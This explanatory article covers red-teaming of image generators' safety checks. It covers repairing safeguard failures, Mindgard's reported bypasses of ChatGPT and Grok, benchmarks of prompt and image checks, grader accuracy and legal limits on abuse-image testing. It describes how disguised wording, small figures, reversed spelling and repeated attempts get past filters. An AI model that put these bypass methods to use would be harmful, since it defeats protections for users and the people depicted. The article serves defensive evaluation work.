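Suspending an abusive account doesn't fix the weakness its owner found, so somebody else can still use it. To fix the weakness, the provider has to find out which safeguard failed and why, change it, and test the change on other requests besides the one that exposed the problem.

### The repair cycle

Suppose a red teamer reports that the prompt "the round white guest who stands in our garden every January" produced a snowman. The provider first tries to reproduce the result. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so a prompt that succeeded once may fail many times. If this prompt produces a snowman 5% of the time, 20 attempts have only a 64% chance of yielding at least one. A useful report therefore includes the prompt, the finished picture, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts.

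The provider then works out which assumption failed by running each check separately on the saved material. Suppose the prompt check gave the prompt a low risk score, and the image check gave the picture 0.72, just below its threshold of 0.8. Cropping the picture to the figure alone raises the score to 0.95. The image check can evidently detect snowmen but misses small ones in large gardens. The odd wording explains only how the request got past the prompt check.

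A single prompt is a poor test of a safeguard because the provider can pass by blocking just that prompt. A test needs a range of prompts that might expose the same weakness, along with some permitted prompts that resemble them.

| Test case | Correct result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt | No snowman | The original fault |
| The same prompt in German | No snowman | Whether the repair depends on English wording |
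| A street with a tiny snowman behind a parked car | No snowman | Small figures without the odd wording |
| A photograph of a field, with an instruction to add a distant snowman | No snowman | The same fault in edited pictures |
| A white lantern in a snowy garden | A lantern | Over-refusal |
| A child in a white coat feeding a carrot to a horse | The child and the horse | Over-refusal |

The provider should hide some of the cases from the people making the repair. If the repaired check catches 98% of the cases they worked with but only 60% of the hidden ones, the repair is fitted too closely to the cases they saw.

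The diagnosis determines which layer to change. Adding "white guest" to the blocklist would stop the reported prompt, but small snowmen would still get past the image check. Scoring several crops of each picture, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3, would help the check catch them. If reviewers couldn't agree whether the picture showed a snowman, someone would have to clarify the policy before any classifier could improve. If the generator kept adding snowmen to ordinary gardens, the provider would do better to change the model.

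Before releasing the repair, the provider compares how often the old and new checks refuse permitted requests. It needs to test a sample of ordinary requests as well as the permitted cases in the table, because a repair can cause unexpected refusals. Extra crops, for example, give the image check more chances to mistake a white gatepost for a snowman.

The provider then keeps all the cases as a regression test and reruns it after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. This includes changes to the generator, since a better generator may decode a disguise, such as reversed spelling, that an unchanged prompt check can't.

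The reruns need enough attempts to mean something. If n independent attempts produce no snowman, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Twenty attempts without a snowman are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

### From conversations to automated tests

In 2025 OpenAI converted thousands of conversations from the manual red teaming of GPT-4o's image generator into automated tests. After each change, software could then check for the weaknesses people had found, with little effort.

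Saved test conversations become less useful as models change, because testers write each follow-up in response to the model's previous answer. If a newer model answers differently, the next saved message may no longer make sense, and the model can pass without being properly challenged. Providers therefore have to keep adding conversations with their current models.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a pass. They can label each prompt with a policy category and check whether the service recognises it, or they can check what the user receives. Suppose snowmen are forbidden and somebody asks for one. If the service doesn't flag the prompt but returns a snowy garden, it fails the first test and passes the second. The results are reversed when an allowed prompt about a garden produces a snowman.

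OpenAI has moved towards judging outcomes, after studying how harm arises in its live products. This helps estimate what users might see, but a strong safeguard can make a weak one hard to notice. If the image check catches everything the prompt check misses, the prompt check's failures won't affect the outcome until someone replaces the image check. A provider still needs separate results for each check to know what to repair.

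### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT and Grok

Mindgard, a British company that sells red teaming, publicised weaknesses in two companies' image tools in 2026. The dates come from Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), a later Mindgard timeline, and news reports.

| Weakness | Found | Reported to the company | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sexualised images of invented and real people | 1 January | 28 January | 19 February |
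| ChatGPT: graphic violent and sexualised images | By May | May | June |
| Grok: similar images from the same kind of prompt | 11 June | 12 June | 14 July |

OpenAI sent only an automated reply to the May report, according to a BBC article reprinted by MyJoyOnline. Mindgard's researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but say they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard claimed that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. OpenAI also said it had fixed an earlier problem with nude deepfakes, but Mindgard made a similar claim about that fix and showed the BBC a new image as evidence.

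If Mindgard is right, OpenAI's early repair probably covered too little beyond the reported wording. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the prompt looked innocent and didn't specify what the pictures should show. A prompt check can detect little in such a request, so blocking the pictures would depend mostly on the image check. The BBC saw pictures of a man with a large head injury and a dead woman covered in blood, which an image check ought to be able to recognise. OpenAI hasn't said which check missed them or which one it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it repaired the right one.

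SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also sent an automated reply. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the prompt still worked for Mindgard a month later, but Grok repeatedly refused it when Axios tried. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may be accurate, because if a prompt succeeds 10% of the time, all five attempts in a row will fail 59% of the time. SpaceXAI didn't answer Axios's request for comment. Its terms of service warn that suggestive or coarse input may lead to sexual or violent output.

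Mindgard has a commercial interest in publicising such weaknesses, and its claims about the failed fix come mostly from its own tests. But an automated reply is a poor way to begin a repair, whoever reports the problem. Someone at the provider has to reproduce the finding, tell the finder when a fix is ready and ideally invite a retest. Mindgard published 22 days after its January report to OpenAI, a short wait compared with the 90 days many software security researchers allow.

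### How public benchmarks collect their cases

A provider can add public test cases to its own, but what those cases can measure depends on how researchers collected them. Adversarial Nibbler, the 2024 contest that Quaye and colleagues ran, relied on volunteers, who can use knowledge of their own cultures and communities to notice failures that a list of known risks would miss. The models it tested are now out of date, so the contest is mainly useful for the kinds of failure it found.

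*JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark that Jin, Weng and colleagues presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, instead combines existing collections. It uses 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 openly unsafe ones and 2,000 adversarial ones from an attack program, and people checked the labels.

This checking exposed a problem with I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues had used to compare versions of Stable Diffusion. Under the new labels, 36.3% of the prompts were safe or irrelevant to image safety, so a prompt check that allows a third of I2P may be correct. Another 35.1% concerned copyright, a category that the original labels didn't have.

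The relabelling isn't conclusive, though, because a prompt that reads as safe can still lead to an unsafe picture. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that 32.0% of the pictures generated from I2P prompts were risky, compared with 74.1% for its own prompts.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* reached that higher figure through heavy selection. Its developers studied the policies of seven companies and platforms and defined 14 categories of risk. They collected 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o rewrite them in clear language, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o then suggested categories for the prompts, and people checked them. The developers ran the prompts through the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded those that didn't produce the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts, each with a written explanation of why its pictures are risky.

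The way the prompts were selected makes the benchmark's results for the eight openly available generators harder to interpret. Stable Diffusion 3 produced risky pictures for 92.3% of prompts on average, more than any other model, and the paper presents this as part of a pattern in which more capable generators carry more risk. But the developers had kept only prompts that worked in their trial with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which partly explains the high rates for those two. The pattern doesn't depend entirely on them, because HiDream, which wasn't used in the selection, reached 90.3%, compared with 79.0% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

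Averages also hide large differences between categories. PixArt-alpha's average of 77.4% is close to Stable Diffusion 1.4's, but PixArt-alpha produced explicit pornography for only 20.8% of the relevant prompts, compared with 97.6% for Stable Diffusion. A developer comparing only their averages would miss this difference, which is probably the most important one.

### What the benchmarks found about defences

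Jin and colleagues tested a range of prompt checks on their mixture of harmless, unsafe and adversarial prompts. The table gives a selection.

| Prompt check | Recall | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 15.6% | 1.6% | 57.0% |
| Microsoft Azure's moderation tool | 32.4% | 0.2% | 77.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 43.8% | 0.1% | 93.3% |
| Google's moderation tool | 75.9% | 9.6% | 90.7% |
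| A trained text classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini with worked examples | 76.6% | 6.7% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 68.0% |

OpenAI's moderation tool missed more than half of the unsafe prompts, but it had the highest AUROC, meaning it was the best at ranking unsafe prompts above harmless ones. Its threshold was evidently set high enough to allow almost no false alarms. A service using the tool could catch more unsafe prompts by lowering the threshold, without retraining it. The text classifier ranked prompts about as well but flagged far more of them, both unsafe and harmless.

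GPT-4o flagged more than half of the harmless prompts, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.8%. The larger model presumably understood the prompts at least as well, so its false alarms may have come from how it interpreted the instructions. Worked examples reduced its false alarm rate to 28.7%, which fits that explanation.

The keyword matcher had poor recall, but *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports a good result for its own tailored keyword filter. GPT-4o's rewriting of the prompts probably helped that filter, because clear prompts tend to contain clear keywords. Jin and colleagues also say that keyword matching causes many false alarms, but in their own test it wrongly flagged only 1.6% of harmless prompts.

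*T2I-RiskyPrompt* is more informative about defences that change the generator itself. It tested nine of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and five appear below. The percentages are the share of prompts that still led to a risky picture. A higher CLIP score means that pictures match ordinary prompts better.

| Defence | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing content | Illegal activity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
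| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 30.97 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 29.99 |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 29.65 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 30.00 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 25.08 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 30.48 |

None of the nine defences was best in every area. TRCE, which fine-tunes the model, almost eliminated pornography with little effect on ordinary pictures, but 40.1% of the prompts about illegal activity still worked. MACE did best in the other three areas, though it degraded ordinary pictures much more. Part of its success may come from drawing everything less faithfully, since a muddled picture is unlikely to count as risky.

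Providers can't assume that a defence proven on nudity will also work on cartoon characters. When the researchers used SafetyDPO and RECE to try to remove copyrighted or political content, both methods left the model unusable. With SPEED, 85.4% of the copyright prompts produced a risky picture, slightly more than the 82.6% with no defence.

### Who decides whether a picture breaks the rule

All these figures depend on a person or program labelling the images. In *RISE*, a study from the AI security company White Circle, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) had people label about 1,300 generated images as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit violations. Only images labelled as explicit violations counted as successful attacks.

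The study measures agreement between the labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of pairs of labellers who agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If 80% of pairs agree and chance would produce 60%, κ is 0.5. κ was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, 0.38 for self-injury and 0.24 for hateful content. The labellers belonged to the research team and presumably knew the criteria well, so outsiders might agree less.

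Persistent disagreement among labellers can show that a rule is ambiguous. If half of them call a picture of stacked white cushions a snowman, the provider should clarify its rule before using that picture for training or testing. A majority vote would give the picture a label without resolving the ambiguity.

Labelling by hand is slow, so most tests use an automatic grader, and graders make mistakes of their own. In Quaye and colleagues' contest, machines labelled as safe 14% of the pictures that people considered harmful. The effect on a measured success rate follows from the grader's recall R and precision P:

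reported rate = true rate × R / P

The grader catches a share R of the true violations, and a share P of everything it flags is a true violation. The table shows the formula's results for three graders that Kharlapenko and colleagues compared with human labels on DALL·E 3 pictures. These results hold if 9% of the pictures are actually explicit and each grader's precision stays as measured.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report |
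|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed written criteria | 67% | 70% | 9.4% |
| InternVL2, a multimodal model | 35% | 79% | 20.3% |
| NudeNet, a nudity detector | 67% | 8% | 1.1% |

The same pictures could therefore yield a success rate of 1% or 20%, depending on the grader. Even Gemini made many errors, but its total was nearly correct because its false alarms happened to cancel out most of its misses. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore used people to confirm their main results.

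A grader accurate enough for one purpose may be useless for another. The grader in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* receives a description of the risky elements to look for and is 91.8% accurate. That is enough to distinguish a defence that lets through 3% of pornography prompts from one that lets through 87%. But if only 1% of a service's pictures were risky, and the grader were equally likely to misjudge safe and risky pictures, it would flag about 9% of them as risky. Because it looks for particular elements, it could also miss a picture that breaks the policy in an unexpected way.

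Repeatedly tuning against a grader makes its mistakes worse. In one of Kharlapenko and colleagues' reruns of earlier attack methods, the original grader counted every attempt as a success, while the calibrated grader counted none. A defender can make the same mistake by adjusting a model until a weak detector stops finding nudity. Using a second grader that was not used in the tuning, or having people check a sample, would reveal the problem.

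### Why success rates differ

The counting rule can change a result as much as the grader does. Suppose a tester makes 30 pictures from each of 33 prompts, 990 in all, and three pictures, each from a different prompt, violate the policy. The attack success rate is 0.3% if the tester counts pictures, but 9.1% if the tester counts prompts that worked at least once.

Researchers have used different rules for counting an attack as successful. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* makes two pictures per prompt and counts a success if either is risky. Jin and colleagues count an adversarial prompt as successful only if it passes the prompt check, it produces prohibited content, the picture passes the image check, a judge confirms the harm, and the result matches what the attacker originally wanted. The last condition makes sense for measuring whether attackers get what they want, but it excludes cases where the provider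 shows a prohibited picture other than the one the attacker sought.

According to EURweb, White Circle reported in October 2026 that 7.8% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 20.7% against Google's Nano Banana 2.1. It counted an attack as successful if any of three images broke the nudity rules.

If the three images are independent, the chance per image r satisfies 1 − (1 − r)³ = 0.078, so

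r = 1 − (1 − 0.078)^(1/3) ≈ 2.7%

The same calculation gives 7.4% for Nano Banana 2.1. But independence is unlikely, because some prompts work much better than others. If all the successes with Flare came from a tenth of the prompts, its rate per image would be about 4.0%. Whatever the pattern, Flare's rate per image must lie between 2.6%, if each successful prompt produced one violative image, and 7.8%, if each produced three.

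OpenAI's own figure for Flare, 1.41%, covers every policy area from violence to politics, while White Circle tested nudity. For sexual content, OpenAI reported 1.04%, which is consistent with two unsafe pictures from 193 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate on OpenAI's test could be as high as about 3.7%, so 2.7% wouldn't clearly contradict OpenAI's result.

The prompts also differed, since OpenAI used a fixed set and White Circle's software searched for ones that got past the safeguards. OpenAI tested its whole safety system with an automatic grader. White Circle used a public developer interface, which for OpenAI's image models offers a strict default moderation setting and a much more permissive one. Neither percentage estimates how often an ordinary user will encounter a nude picture.

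Comparisons within one test are more informative. White Circle's rates for the previous models were 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 and 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, so both newer models did worse. OpenAI, however, found no significant difference between Flare and Images 2.0. Perhaps the safeguards hold up against known prompts but fail more easily when testers search for new ones. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports White Circle's suggestion that more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or that developers may have put capabilities ahead of safety. White Circle has proved neither explanation.

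News coverage confused the numbers further. The headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) says ChatGPT produced nudes in 13% of cases, but EURweb's breakdown shows that the figure is for DALL·E 3, a model from 2023.

Neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered questions about the results from the news site Ars Technica. White Circle says it shared the results with some AI companies, and it has withheld the successful prompts and the unsafe pictures. According to Infobae, lead author Kharlapenko complained that image generators have no agreed minimum standard for this kind of test. White Circle wants governments to require independent evaluations. Such a rule would probably bring it business, but providers now choose their own prompts, graders and counting rules, which makes their results hard to compare.

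### How instructions shape what testers find

Two teams can also get different results because they were told to look for different things. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some testers were told only to make the system behave badly, while others were given a narrow risk and a definition of each kind of harm. The exercises lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks.

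To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five language models. The broadest and the most specific descriptions of a risk both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions also led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm.

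The results for detail are the most convincing because the researchers varied detail directly. Differences in length, examples and definitions came mostly from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways, so their effects are hard to separate. The experiment used software to attack language models, so human testers of image generators may respond differently.

A higher success rate isn't always better for a provider. If the instructions include one example, such as a snowman made of sand, testers may produce 50 more sand figures and miss other kinds of failure, such as a puddle with a carrot in it. A provider looking for unknown weaknesses could give some testers broad instructions and others specific ones, and compare the kinds of failure each group finds. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether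 a category has no reported failures because the safeguard worked or because nobody tested it.

### Legal limits on testing for child abuse images

Testing whether a model can generate images of child sexual abuse may itself be a crime if the test succeeds, but the need for testing is growing. Watson reports that in the first half of 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, found 6,310 AI-generated images that count as abuse material under UK law, about 40% more than in all of 2025. The foundation wants developers to test new models thoroughly before release.

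In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. Pseudo-photographs include computer-generated images that look like photographs. The Act's defence of having a legitimate reason applies to showing, distributing or possessing such an image, but not to making one. The Act has a narrow exception for making one when necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a company shouldn't assume this covers a product test.

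In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this risk. The power would protect only authorised testers and activities, so anyone planning a test needs to confirm that it is in force and that they are authorised.

US federal law prohibits producing or possessing child sexual abuse images, and its definition includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from real ones. A separate provision covers obscene drawings and other depictions of children. As of 2025, these statutes had no general exception for red teaming. The law provides a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities, but this defence was not written for a programme that deliberately generates them.

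Researchers therefore have to test safeguards without producing the prohibited picture, which is why Creţu and colleagues used their harmless stand-in. A provider can also test its prompt check with the generator switched off, so no picture results, though it still needs legal advice about the prompts. Image checks are harder to test, because only an organisation that may lawfully hold real abuse material can measure their recall on it. A red teamer who gets such an image by accident should stop, make no copies and follow a reporting procedure agreed with lawyers before the test began. In the United States, an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.
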